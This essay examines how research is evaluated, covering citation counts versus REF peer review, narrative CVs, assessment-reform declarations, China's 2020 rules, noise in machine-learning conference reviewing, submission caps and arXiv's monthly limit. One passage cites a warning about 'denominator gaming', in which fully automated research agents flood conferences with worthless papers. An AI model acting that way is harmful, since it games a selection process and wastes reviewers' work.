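Counting papers takes little effort, anyone can check the count, and a committee member who dislikes a candidate can't change it. These advantages help explain why the practice spread. Shu, Liu and Larivière (2022) recount in *China's Research Evaluation Reform* that Nanjing University was the first in China to judge research by the number of papers in the Science Citation Index. It went on to top the national rankings, and other universities copied it. Many Chinese scholars also considered such counts fairer than peer review, because they thought personal connections and seniority swayed reviewers.

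A count of a researcher's papers still depends on other people's opinions, because journals sent the papers to reviewers. But the reviewers work for many different journals and usually have no stake in who gets a post at her university, while members of her department's committee may well have one.

Reading papers also takes a lot of time. British universities submitted 190,962 publications to the 2014 Research Excellence Framework (REF), the country's national assessment of research. If two people had each spent half an hour on every publication, the reading alone would have taken about 110 working years. A database can supply citation counts for most of these publications almost instantly, so if using the counts led to the same results, the expense of reading would be hard to justify.

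### Citations and peer review in Britain

In the UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF), expert panels award each publication up to four stars, and the results help decide how much money universities get. In 2017–18, an English university received about £10,000 for each four-star publication and £2,000 for each three-star one. *The Metric Tide*, an official 2015 report, found a correlation of only 0.2 to 0.4 between star ratings and citations, and recommended that metrics support expert judgement but not replace it. Yet most studies of earlier British assessments had found correlations of 0.6 or 0.7.

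Traag and Waltman (2018), in *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review in the UK*, think the difference may arise because *The Metric Tide* compared stars and citations for individual publications, while the earlier studies compared whole departments or universities. They argue that institutions are the right thing to compare because the REF exists to judge institutions. They also argue that errors in the citation counts of single papers may cancel out across many papers.

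A simplified example shows how much averaging over many papers can help. Suppose that a paper's citations and its panel score both equal its true quality plus some luck, with enough luck that the two correlate at 0.3 for single papers. Suppose also that a tenth of the variation in quality is between departments. If each department submits 100 papers, the departments' average citations and average scores correlate at 0.82, because the luck averages out and the differences between departments remain. If each submits five, the correlation is only 0.38. By the same reasoning, citations are only slightly more reliable for a hiring committee comparing people with five papers each than for someone comparing single papers. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that affect a whole department, for instance if it works on a topic that few other people cite.

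For each institution and field, Traag and Waltman compared the share of submitted papers that were among the 10% most cited for their topic and year with the share that received four stars. The correlation was above 0.8 in economics, clinical medicine, chemistry and public health, and reached 0.86 in physics. In mathematics it was only 0.39. The mathematics correlation rose to 0.96 when they compared total numbers of highly cited and four-star papers, but that is a poor guide to quality, because a department with 200 papers will have more of both than a department with 20, even if citations and stars are unrelated. In the arts and humanities, the citation database covered only 10% to 30% of the submitted publications, so citations could hardly replace panels there.

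Two panels that read the same papers would also disagree to some extent. Nobody ran the REF twice, so Traag and Waltman simulated a second panel, once with little random disagreement and once with a lot. Replacing the physics panel with citations would change the typical department's share of four-star papers, which averages about 30%, by almost 3 percentage points. That is less than one point more than the change from a second panel with a lot of disagreement. The typical physics department's funding would change by 12%, compared with 10% to 15% for a second panel in many fields. Traag and Waltman conclude that citations may offer an alternative to peer review in physics, clinical medicine and public health. This conclusion depends on how much disagreement they assumed, because citations would compare less well with more consistent panels.

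An Elsevier analysis found correlations of only about 0.3 between citations and panel ratings in physics and clinical medicine. Traag and Waltman think the main reason is probably that Elsevier included all of an institution's publications, not just the ones it submitted. If so, citations agree with the panels partly because universities had already chosen their best papers. A system that just added up citations would lose that selection.

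Traag and Waltman deliberately don't address whether metrics create bad incentives. They measured the agreement in a system where citations did not determine funding, so researchers had less reason to inflate them. Italian scientists cited themselves and one another more after citations began to count towards promotion, and British scientists might do the same. The agreement is evidence that citations were a decent measure of a large physics department in 2014, but it doesn't show that they would remain a decent measure if they became a target.

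### Limits on submitted work

Britain's research assessments use peer review and have not needed to count papers, because they limit how many each researcher can submit. The 1989 assessment allowed two publications per person. The 1992 assessment also asked universities for their total number of publications, but the 1996 assessment did not. By 2014 the standard was four publications per researcher.

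Under a limit, a fifth paper earns nothing, so a researcher who already has four good ones has no reason to split her next study. The star system also penalises splitting. A four-star paper split into two three-star papers would bring in £4,000 a year instead of £10,000, and would use up two of her four places. But a researcher with only three papers gains by splitting a study to fill the fourth place, because everyone is expected to reach the limit. She also gains if she can split a very good study into two papers that each earn four stars.

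The most likely new target is the small number of papers that could earn the top rating. In Higginson and Munafò's model, scientists run small, unreliable studies when committees look at only a few striking papers, and the £8,000 gap between three and four stars heavily rewards striking papers. Whether scientists respond this way depends on whether panels can recognise an unreliable result. Universities could also raise their scores by recruiting people who already have four-star papers, which would reward the recruits without producing any new research.

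A rise in the share of four-star papers wouldn't show that the limit had improved research, because the panels' standards can also change. Traag and Waltman cite a 2015 study by Wooding and colleagues, which found that the 2014 panels were less strict than the 2008 panels. The change in the rules between 1992 and 1996 is a better test. If universities had been publishing partly to raise the total they reported in the 1992 assessment, British output should have slowed relative to other countries' once the assessment dropped that total.

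Some Chinese critics of paper counts want a similar system. *Reflections on the withdrawal of medical articles* recommends judging researchers by representative works, after cases of fraud and of companies selling articles. It also proposes a regularly updated list of disreputable journals, whose articles universities would ignore. The list would remove the easiest places to publish, but authors who want quick papers could move to journals that aren't on it yet. Machine learning conferences have tried to limit numbers earlier by capping how many papers an author may submit.

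### Narrative CVs

In a narrative CV, a researcher describes a few contributions in prose instead of listing all her papers. The Swiss National Science Foundation, Switzerland's main public research funder, introduced this format in 2022. Applicants describe their major achievements and refer to selected works. They also give their education, employment and "net academic age", which is the full-time equivalent of the years since their doctorate.

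This removes the reward for publishing more papers or publishing in journals with a higher impact factor. Applicants may instead focus on presenting themselves well, which would give an advantage to universities with staff who help write applications. They might also pursue achievements because they make a good story. For example, an outreach project that sounds impressive in an application may have reached very few people.

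CultureBase's *Evaluation of the Unified Evaluation Procedure and standardised CV format* (2024), which the foundation commissioned, combined a survey, 27 interviews and an analysis of 3,137 proposals and 6,756 CVs. Applicants and external reviewers generally liked the format. Members of the evaluation panels were less convinced, and many said that they still looked up publication lists. The CV makes this easy because it includes the applicant's ORCID number, which links to their publications. CultureBase recommended that panel members who wanted a publication record use ORCID, and that the foundation tell them that impact factors and h-indices were unacceptable.

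Panels have a practical reason to look for a list of papers. Varga and Kaltenbrunner (2024) point out in *Narrative CVs* that reviewers have to agree on what quality means and compare very different applicants, and that metrics have traditionally helped them do so. Lists of papers are easier to compare than narratives. If panel members look up the lists in private, the count still affects the decision, but the applicant no longer knows how much.

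The Swiss evaluation gives better evidence of how people used the new CV than of what it changed. All the proposals it analysed came in after the change, and the survey reached only 25% of applicants, 23% of panel members and 17% of external reviewers. People with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. The evaluators found no disadvantage for applicants who described contributions other than publications, which should reassure anyone afraid to leave out a paper to make room for them.

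Comparing grants awarded before and after 2022 would not isolate the effect of the CV either, because that year the foundation also introduced a new rating scale, individual voting and the option of a lottery between equally good proposals near the funding line. The lottery has its own effect on incentives, since an extra paper can't improve an applicant's chances in the draw, though it might help her get into it.

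The University of Glasgow gave narrative CVs from eight researchers to a mock panel of ten people, including representatives of three British funders. An exercise of that size can reveal confusing instructions, but it is too small to measure whether the format changes who wins. A funder could test that by giving the same applications to two panels, one with narrative CVs and one with conventional ones, and comparing their choices.

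### Declarations and what has followed them

The 2012 San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA) asks institutions to judge research on its own merits, not by the journal that published it. More than 20,000 people and 2,000 organisations had endorsed it by September 2025, according to Maryam Sayab of the Asian Council of Science Editors, writing on the academic publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen. She cites University College London, which rewrote its promotion criteria to move away from journal metrics. DORA's central principle removes the impact factor as a target, but a university could follow it and still ask for ten papers. Universities would also be more tempted to use citations to a researcher's own articles instead.

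The Leiden Manifesto, a 2015 set of principles for using research metrics, accepts metrics as a support for expert judgement. It also asks evaluators to protect research that matters locally but attracts few citations, such as a study of one region's farming. Committees that follow it would have to decide what counts as locally relevant. Researchers could then present ordinary work as local, but that would probably do less harm than ignoring work that matters locally.

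Signatories of the Agreement on Reforming Research Assessment (2022) promise to recognise a wider range of contributions, rely mainly on peer review, stop using journal and publication metrics inappropriately, and avoid rankings. Most of them belong to the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA). Researchers' new targets would depend on what each institution decides to recognise. If a promotion committee counted published datasets, for example, researchers could split one dataset into three, just as they can split a paper.

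The agreement had 921 signatories in early 2026, according to SwissCore's *ARRA 3 years on*. Each one has to publish an action plan within a year of signing, and CoARA's *Action Plans Analysis* counted 288 plans by June 2026, about 31% of the early 2026 total. Some of the others signed recently and still have time. Leiden Madtrics' *Launch of a new tool to track CoARA signatories* cautions that signing does not show how seriously an organisation takes the agreement, and that the plans may differ in ambition.

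The European Commission published an independent study of the agreement in June 2026. The study covered 263 action plans and interviews with 15 signatories. SwissCore reports that most plans specifically addressed the commitment to recognise diverse contributions, but only about one in six gave details on avoiding rankings. Many institutions said they could not finish their reforms because they were waiting for national laws, funders' rules or ministry decisions. ERA Portal Austria's *Study shows growing progress on research assessment reform across Europe* (2026) notes that the study does not judge whether the reform has succeeded.

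Action plans state intentions, so they can't show that committees decide differently or that researchers publish differently. A CoARA working group's survey of current practice suggests that little has changed so far. SwissCore reports that publication counts, grant income and citations still carried the most weight, while teaching, reviewing and mentoring remained undervalued. Signatories have until 2027 to complete one review of their assessment practices, according to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects. Those reviews would be more informative if they included committees' decisions on actual cases from before and after the change.

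### China's rules of 2020

China moved from encouraging the use of paper counts to prohibiting it. The government had criticised the practice in 2011 and 2018 without much effect. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, local health workers learned from a paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the new virus spread between people, and the public accused researchers of putting publication first. The science and education ministries issued new rules in February 2020.

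Universities could no longer set numerical targets for papers in the Science Citation Index or pay researchers for them (Li, 2020, *The End of Publish or Perish?*). A third of publications were to be oriented towards Chinese journals (Zhang and Sivertsen, 2020). Research money could be used for open-access fees, which authors or their institutions pay to make an article free to read, only if the paper was in a high-quality journal. Shu and colleagues estimate that this restriction would have excluded between 58,769 and 83,961 of the 89,165 open-access papers that Chinese institutions published in 2018, depending on which journal ranking defined quality.

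The last rule weakens the reform, because both rankings that Shu and colleagues considered define a high-quality journal as one in the top quarter of its field. The rules removed the bonus for each paper, but a researcher who needs her fees paid still has to aim for a highly ranked journal.

Shu and colleagues saw no immediate change in how Chinese researchers published. In 2020 these researchers had a record 590,649 papers in the Web of Science, but many of the papers must have reported work that began before the rules, so the figure is weak evidence of the rules' effect. According to *The Securitization of Science* (2026), China's output in Scopus, another large database, rose from about 604,000 publications in 2018 to 1.31 million in 2025. Papers without foreign co-authors grew from 77% to 82% of that output, and their citation impact rose from about 15% below the world average for their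 fields to roughly the average.

This did not test the reform, because Chinese science may have grown even faster without the rules. A policy that favours Chinese journals could also raise the total if Scopus indexes them, and the rise in citations could reflect either better research or a larger number of Chinese papers citing other Chinese papers. A more convincing test would compare universities by the bonuses that Quan, Chen and Shu recorded before the ban. If the money was driving output, growth should have slowed more after the ban at the universities that had paid the most than at those that had paid little.

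The evidence on old habits comes mostly from documents. All 31 provincial-level governments responded to the ministries within a year, but 15 just forwarded the new rules. The other 16 issued their own documents, none of which named an alternative to indexed papers. The education ministry also kept promoting its Double First-Class programme, which uses indexed publications and citations to decide which universities get extra money. This study concludes that the documents are more of a communication exercise than a strong reform, which is the source of the Times Higher Education headline *China’s promised research reform ‘little more than PR exercise’*.

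Shu and colleagues also write that some universities got round the ban by giving each paper a score and converting the scores into salary at the end of the year. They cite a 2017 study by Quan, Chen and Shu, which predates the ban. It can show that universities already knew this method, but not that they adopted it because of the ban. The method would still be legal under the new rules, which prohibit only direct payments for individual papers.

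There is similar uncertainty about research misconduct, which critics had blamed on the bonuses. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* cites a survey published in 2024 in which 53.7% of residents at 17 hospitals in southwest China admitted to at least one form of misconduct. The article suggests that pressure from the Double First-Class programme may explain why problems have persisted since the ban. But the survey covered misconduct at any time, so some of it may have happened before 2020, and the survey has no earlier figure for comparison.

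The ministries want peer review to replace the counts, but this brings back the problem of personal connections, which made the counts attractive to many Chinese scholars. Chinese universities could reduce this problem by using reviewers from other provinces or countries, which would cost more, or by publishing the reviewers' reasons so that rejected candidates could challenge them.

### Researchers who move between systems

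Reforms like these are riskier for early-career researchers than for the people who introduce them. Suppose a doctoral student's university has stopped counting papers, so she spends a year preparing a dataset for others to use and finishes with two papers instead of four. Her department may be pleased, and her supervisor, who has a permanent post, loses nothing. But if she applies for jobs in a country where committees still count papers, she will have two fewer to show, and the dataset may not help. Biomedical promotion guidelines, for example, hardly ever mention data sharing.

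A cautious student will therefore keep publishing as if the old rules applied. This could make a reform look ineffective even if her university's committees follow it faithfully, because she is responding to the committees she expects to judge her later. Funders and ministries can cause the same problem within one country when a university changes its criteria but its staff still depend on grants from an agency that counts papers.

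Narrative CVs can also help younger researchers, who have had less time to build a long publication list. The Swiss format uses net academic age to account for career breaks and part-time work. Whether the student gains or loses overall depends on how many of her possible employers have changed their rules. In the Netherlands, all 13 research universities have signed the European agreement, but only 2 of the 37 publicly funded universities of applied sciences have, according to Leiden Madtrics. A student who expects to stay at a Dutch research university can take the new criteria fairly seriously, if the universities carry them out. One who expects to take a postdoc abroad also has to consider the rules there.

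## Machine-learning conferences: selection and submission limits

Machine-learning researchers who apply for jobs abroad probably face less uncertainty than most scientists about how committees will judge their publications, because committees in many countries recognise the same few conferences. The three largest general ones are NeurIPS, ICLR and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). A paper in one of them counts as a finished publication, like a journal article in biology, and many authors never publish a journal version.

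### Why the field publishes at conferences

The usual argument for conferences is speed. A journal can take a year or more to decide on a paper, while a conference has to decide before it meets. ICLR set a submission deadline of 25 September 2026 for its 2027 meeting and promised decisions by 16 December, less than twelve weeks later.

Volunteers review the papers without seeing the authors' names. NeurIPS submissions get about three reviews each. ICLR reports that its 19,525 submissions in 2026 received 76,139 reviews, or about four each. Authors then have about two weeks to answer the reviews and revise the paper, a stage known as the rebuttal. Finally, the reviewers discuss the paper with an area chair, a senior researcher who oversees the reviews for a batch of submissions.

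Machine-learning conferences accept about a quarter of submissions. ICLR accepted 5,355 papers in 2026, or 27.4% of all submissions. But authors withdrew 5,042 papers, many presumably after reading poor reviews, and 39% of the papers that received a decision were accepted. A paper rejected by ICLR can go to ICML, whose deadline is usually in late January, and then to NeurIPS, whose deadline is usually in May, so it can have three chances in a year.

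Researchers can make their work available without a conference by posting it on the preprint server arXiv before or during review. At ICML in 2026, accepted papers could appear in the proceedings without their authors attending or presenting a talk or poster. For researchers who post their papers and don't attend, acceptance is mainly a mark of approval.

Conference acceptance matters because hiring committees have little else to go on. ICLR lists helping institutions allocate jobs, tenure, grants and computing power as one purpose of peer review, since a paper's impact often becomes visible only years later. Evaluators started using the impact factor for much the same reason.

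Reiter (2026) writes in *what is the purpose of acl conferences* that many people are told they need a certain number of papers at good venues to start or finish a doctorate, get a job or win promotion. He suspects that this explains much of the growth in submissions to the main language technology conferences. He sees no reason to spend unpaid time reviewing papers whose main purpose is to improve someone else's CV, and thinks many reviewers feel the same. If he is right, turning acceptance into a target also makes it a worse measure, because it discourages reviewers.

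### How far two committees agree

NeurIPS tested its reviewing in 2014 and 2021 by sending a sample of submissions to two independent committees. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, summarise the results and use them to build a model of conference reviewing. In both years, the second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted. If each committee had accepted a random quarter of the papers, the second would have rejected about three quarters of the first's choices. The real committees therefore agreed more than they would have by chance, but their results were closer to chance than to full agreement.

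The two committees agreed less about the very best papers. In 2021 each committee chose 25 to 29 papers for talks or for "spotlights", a distinction above an ordinary poster, and only three papers were on both lists.

The model by Arbuzov and colleagues treats each review score as the paper's quality plus random error. In 2014, the two committees' average scores for 166 papers had a correlation of 0.55. If the quality of papers has a variance of 1, each review has an error variance of v, and each average covers three reviews, the correlation between the two averages should be

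$$\frac{1}{1 + v/3}.$$

Setting this to 0.55 gives a v of about 2.45, so a single review contains far more error than information about quality. Arbuzov and colleagues fitted this number to the scores, and the model then predicted that two lists of accepted papers would overlap by 50.5%, close to the actual 50% in 2014 and 49% in 2021.

In the model, a paper that ranks between the top 3% and the top 10% of submissions has a 74% chance of acceptance, and a paper from the bottom half has a 5% chance. The bottom half is so large that it still supplies about one accepted paper in ten. The best papers nearly always get in and the worst rarely do, but acceptance is largely random for the many papers near the cutoff. argmin's *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, a blog post about ICML, overstates this randomness by calling the accepted papers a "random subset" of the submissions.

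Agreement between committees also doesn't show that they are right, because reviewers can share a bias. Arbuzov and colleagues added an effect of presentation (polished figures and fluent prose, for example) to their model, with half the variance of quality. The two committees then agreed on more of the accepted papers, 56%, but the chance of acceptance for papers in the top 3% to 10% fell from 75% to 66%.

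Citations are an imperfect outside check on peer review. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, found in 2021 that review scores had no correlation with later citations among the accepted papers. Among rejected papers later published elsewhere, higher scores did go with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Some of this contrast probably comes from the narrower range of scores among accepted papers, which weakens any correlation. Still, a hiring committee chooses mostly among people with accepted papers, and the scores do little to distinguish between them.

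### Why noisy selection rewards more papers

A researcher could spend a year on one paper that is better than 90% of submissions, or divide the time among several weaker ones. A committee that judged papers perfectly and accepted the best quarter would take the strong paper and reject all of the weaker ones in the table below. The comparison changes greatly with three reviews per paper and the amount of error that Arbuzov and colleagues estimate.

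| Papers written | Share of submissions each one beats | Chance that each gets in | Expected acceptances, one attempt | Expected acceptances, up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 66% | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 70% | 34% | 0.67 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 60% | 23% | 0.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 50% | 16% | 0.63 | 1.61 |

After one attempt, the four plans are almost equal. Resubmitting after rejection soon stops helping the strong paper, but it gives the weaker ones more chances of getting lenient reviewers. A committee that counts acceptances would therefore prefer a researcher who wrote three mediocre papers to one who wrote a single very good paper.

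The result depends on how quickly quality falls as the researcher divides her time. If two papers would each beat only half of submissions, she could expect 0.31 acceptances from submitting each once, less than half of what the single strong paper would bring. The result also depends on how many acceptances she needs. A student who needs one to graduate has a 66% chance with the strong paper and a 56% chance with two weaker ones, so a requirement of one paper favours quality even with noisy reviewers. The table also assumes that reviewers at different conferences make independent errors, which may be too optimistic, and that authors don't improve a paper between attempts, which is too pessimistic.

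Each resubmission makes more work for everyone else because it needs several more reviews. Resubmission also has a slight downside for authors at ICLR, which publishes rejected and withdrawn papers with their authors' names.

### What reviewers look for

ICLR asks reviewers to judge whether a paper's claims are correct and whether they are significant. It describes correctness as mostly objective but often very laborious to check, and significance as entirely subjective. A reviewer with four papers to judge may be tempted to rely instead on whether a paper reports a higher score on a familiar benchmark, a standard test researchers use to compare their systems, because scores are quick to compare and look objective.

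In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt complained that rapid progress had encouraged the attitude that strong results excuse weak arguments. They described papers that credited an improvement to a new model design when the real cause was better tuning of the model's settings. If reviewers require an improved score for acceptance, an author has little reason to run the comparison that would reveal the cause. The author also has a reason to avoid questions whose answers aren't scores, such as why a method works or whether an earlier result holds up.

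Their essay is eight years old, and it critiqued papers rather than measuring what reviewers accept. A direct test would give reviewers the same paper with and without a benchmark improvement and compare their ratings. A weaker test could use ICLR's public reviews to check whether reviewers who complain that a paper lacks such an improvement score it lower than its other reviewers do.

In 2026 NeurIPS tried to widen what reviewers value. According to Voss (2026), in *ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails*, authors now choose a type of contribution, and reviewers judge novelty relative to that type instead of applying one standard to every paper. The types give formal recognition to negative results and infrastructure work. This should help researchers who spend a year showing that a popular method doesn't work, if reviewers follow the instruction. Authors may also learn which type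 has the most lenient reviewers and relabel their papers to fit it.

ICLR has asked experienced authors to submit their "slow science" and most complete work, instead of the kind of project they would have submitted five years ago and can now finish in half the time. But two of these shorter projects still add more publications to a CV than one ambitious project that takes as long as both. Authors who follow this advice therefore put themselves at a disadvantage unless hiring committees also change how they evaluate candidates.

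### More submissions than reviewers can handle

| Conference | Submissions |
|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2021 | 9,122 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 30,709 |
| ICLR 2025 | 11,603 |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 |
| ICLR 2027 | more than 60,000 (projected) |

The NeurIPS totals and the ICLR projection come from Arbuzov and colleagues, who took the projection from a news report in *Nature*. The projection could prove too high once the organisers remove incomplete and invalid papers. Totals also differ between sources. Raffel (2026), in *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era*, puts NeurIPS 2026 at around 40,000 submissions, and the two accounts of ICML 2026 give 24,661 and more than 33,000. The higher figures may include abstracts that never became full papers.

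The number of reviewers has grown much more slowly than the number of submissions. At ICLR, submissions rose by 68% between 2025 and 2026, while the number of reviewers rose by 18%, to 21,674, according to a fact sheet from ICLR (2026). Assuming two hours per review, Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that NeurIPS reviewers spent 184,000 hours on the 2026 submissions, about 92 years of full-time work, and that three quarters of this time went to papers that the conference rejected.

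Li and colleagues attributed almost all of the growth at ICLR up to 2025 to a larger number of authors. Language models have since made papers much easier to write. ICLR agrees that much of the growth came before capable AI tools, but says these tools can now generate "paper-shaped objects" for people who can't verify the claims in them. It says many established researchers also feel pressure to use the tools to publish more, because jobs have become more competitive.

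If a conference accepts a fixed share of submissions, people can also get more genuine papers accepted by adding worthless ones. Suppose it takes a quarter of 10,000 papers, or 2,500. If someone adds 2,000 worthless papers, the conference will accept 3,000, and the additional 500 places will go mostly to genuine papers that would otherwise have been rejected. Shan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn of "denominator gaming" by fully automated research agents. ICLR's acceptance rate fell from 32% to 27% between 2025 and 2026 as submissions rose. A falling rate makes the tactic less effective, but it also means that more sound papers are rejected and resubmitted to the next conference.

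Overworked reviewers have also turned to AI. In 2026, ICML let some reviewers use language models and forbade it to others. The organisers hid watermarks in the papers to detect when a reviewer had given a paper to a language model. According to argmin, they flagged about 800 reviews and rejected about 500 papers whose authors had broken the ban. Voss reports that scores under the two policies differed by only 0.002 points, so either many reviewers ignored the rules or the permitted use changed little. In either case, the comparison is of little help in judging the quality of the reviews.

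### Caps at ICLR and CVPR

ICLR introduced two limits for its 2027 conference. No author may appear on more than 20 submissions. An author may also appear on only one submission that has no "reciprocal reviewer" (someone qualified to review other papers in return) among its authors. Authors qualify with a single accepted paper at a listed conference or journal in machine learning or a neighbouring field. ICLR says that if authors exceed a limit, the organisers reject their surplus papers at random without review, so nobody can submit 30 papers and keep the best 20.

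ICLR adopted the rule about reciprocal reviewers to address a shortage of experts. About 20% of submissions to its 2026 conference had no author on the reviewing committee, and about 40% of these came from authors who had submitted several such papers. ICLR rejected a quarter of them without review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the committee. But some were excellent, so the organisers limited such submissions instead of banning them.

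ICLR identified the papers by comparing their authors with the list of committee members. This method could also include papers by qualified people who didn't review that year. A quarter of 20% of 19,525 submissions would be about 980 papers, but ICLR counted only 779 rejections without review in total, so the two counts must cover different sets of papers.

Fewer than 0.2% of authors would have exceeded the cap of 20 submissions the previous year. Many of them had unusually low acceptance rates, and none had more than 20 papers accepted. The organisers find it hard to imagine anyone contributing meaningfully to 20 papers. They set the cap that high because junior researchers in large groups can't always control which papers their supervisor joins, and a sudden strict limit could have prevented them from submitting a paper. CVPR, the computer vision conference, allows 25.

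First-time authors can get around the one-paper limit by adding a qualified co-author, and ICLR acknowledges that this gives established researchers an incentive to sell or trade "gift authorships" on work they had no part in. Under whole counting, adding a gift author does not reduce the real authors' credit.

A gift author also does little to relieve the shortage of reviewers. An author with three or more submissions must review at least six papers. If one qualified researcher joins 20 papers by newcomers, those papers will need about 80 reviews, but the researcher has to write only six. The cap of 20 prevents a researcher from joining even more papers, which was one of the organisers' reasons for it.

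### ICML's rule against slicing

ICML's 2026 rules directly address salami-slicing. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues call the practice "thinly sliced contributions" and define it as submitting a large number of papers with small variations on the same theme. Under the rules, each paper an author submits to the conference counts as earlier work for the author's other submissions. Authors must cite and discuss their related submissions in each paper and give reviewers anonymous copies, so that reviewers can judge how much each paper adds to the others.

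This rule targets slicing more precisely than a cap does. It weakens the case for each paper when a researcher divides one study among three, but it does not penalise a researcher who submits six unrelated papers. The rule relies on authors to admit that their papers are related, although the organisers know who wrote each paper and can check. It does not cover slices submitted to different conferences, or to the same conference in different years.

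The penalties also fall on people who put their names on many papers. ICML may reject every submission by any author of an offending paper, even if that author knew nothing about the offence. Suppose each paper from a laboratory has a 1% chance of breaking a rule. If the head of the laboratory has her name on 20 of them, there is an 18% chance that at least one will break a rule, and ICML could then reject all 20. This gives her a reason to check the papers or take her name off those she hasn't read. But a student whose only submission is one of the other 19 could lose it because of a paper the student didn't work on.

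### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

arXiv accepts papers without peer review, though volunteer moderators check that they are suitable. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, announced a new limit from 1 October 2026 as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

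Each person may now submit at most two papers a month. The moderators' complaints include thin papers on narrow subjects and studies artificially split into parts, according to the Russian news outlet The Insider (2026). Submissions to the artificial intelligence section have risen more than sixfold in two years. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blames a relatively small share of authors who send many poor papers. Good papers then wait for days or even weeks, according to *AI 灌水稿激增* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet IT之家.

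Boboris says that preprint servers are seeing a sharp increase in submissions per author. Li and colleagues found that average output per author in computer science was flat between 2021 and 2025. Both can be true if the increase is recent or if, as Dietterich suggests, a few authors are responsible for it. arXiv could settle the question by publishing how many papers its most frequent submitters send.

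The limit applies only to the person who uploads a paper, so telescoper (2026), an astrophysics blog, predicts that large collaborations will take turns. Five colleagues could post 120 papers a year this way. The limit would mostly stop people who mass-produce papers alone, which may be arXiv's aim. Almost everyone could still split one study into two papers without reaching the limit, since few people write more than 24 papers a year without help. Rejected papers also count, so prolific authors have some reason to submit their better ones.

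### A simulation of the limits

Arbuzov and colleagues used their model to test such limits. They added authors whose ability has a correlation of 0.5 with the quality of their papers, and simulated three conference cycles so that some authors would have a past acceptance. They compared ICLR's rule for new authors with two stricter rules of their own. One admits a paper only if an author has a past acceptance, and the other lets each lead author submit only the two papers she rates highest. They didn't simulate the caps of 20 and 25 because these affect so few authors.

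| Rule | Papers blocked | Reviewing hours saved | Share of the best 3% of papers accepted | Newest authors' share of blocked papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | – | – | 91% | – |
| ICLR's rule for new authors | 3.6% | 4% | 89% | 76% |
| Past acceptance required | 10% | 10% | 84% | 68% |
| Two papers per lead author | 24% | 24% | 89% | 29% |

The newest authors made up about 29% of all authors in the model, so the first two rules affected them much more than other authors. These rules also did little to raise quality. Authors with a past acceptance were only about a tenth of a standard deviation more able than the rest, because the same noisy reviewers had decided those acceptances. The two-paper limit removed weaker work, since authors dropped the papers they thought weakest, but it also removed about 6% of the best 3% of papers before review.

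The simulation probably makes ICLR's rule look worse than it is. It assumes that new authors' papers are as good as everyone else's on average. At ICLR, papers with no author on the committee succeeded about half as often as others, and reviewers didn't see authors' names, so reputation can't explain most of the difference. The simulation also leaves out low-effort submissions, which are a large part of the reason for the rule. Its estimate that the rule saves little work is more believable. About 8% of submissions in 2026 came from authors with several papers with no author on the committee, and the rule would still have allowed some of them. ICLR expects the share to be much higher for 2027.

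A more serious limitation is that the simulated authors write the same papers whatever the rules are. The model therefore can't show whether a cap would lead researchers to put the time saved into their remaining papers, as the organisers hope, or how many people would add gift authors. The work is a preprint by three independent researchers who use it to argue for a different system, and the comparison with that system depends on assumptions that no conference has tested.

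Under their proposal, an AI program first rejects the weakest fifth of submissions. Other authors then rank short summaries of the remaining papers in sets of ten, with twenty people ranking each summary. Only the top 30% of submissions get three full reviews. In the simulation, this process takes 3.4 hours per submission instead of 6. It accepts 95.5% of papers that rank between the top 3% and the top 10%, and 0.3% of papers from the bottom half instead of 5%.

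The last figure would matter most to someone deciding how many papers to write. A researcher who submits 20 papers from the bottom half, the most that ICLR now allows, can expect one acceptance under the present system and 0.06 under the proposal. Submitting many weak papers would therefore gain her little, and a cap would be less necessary. But the proposal's advantage depends on how well people can judge a paper from a short summary. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that one judgement of a summary is as accurate as a full review today, though their system still beats the present one when the summary rankings have three times as much error.

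Authors would also adapt to the new test. The summary states the problem, the idea, the claimed result and the evidence, and most papers would succeed or fail on those. Full reviewers would check that the finalists had delivered what they claimed, which would limit exaggeration, but a careful study with a complicated answer might never reach those reviewers. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that ranking by summaries could favour work that is easy to summarise and hard to dispute, and that the only way to find out is to try it at a conference.

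## Which alignment research appears at machine-learning conferences

If reviewers prefer some kinds of paper, researchers who need acceptances have reason to choose their topics accordingly. AI safety is a good field in which to look for this, because much of its research appears outside the conferences. In a 2026 count, a language model used titles and abstracts to sort all 55,794 papers accepted by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019 into four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper one of 17 topics.

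| Year | AI safety papers | All accepted papers | AI safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Because safety papers are rare, even a low rate of false alarms by the model could inflate the count a lot. If it had wrongly labelled 1% of the other papers as safety papers, more than 500 of the 2,328 it counted would be errors. But it found only nine safety papers among the 2,701 from 2019, so at most 0.33% of that year's papers can have been false alarms. The same rate would produce about 40 false alarms in 2026. The rate may be higher now, since many ordinary papers about language models mention safety, but it would have to be 25 times higher to explain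 the whole rise.

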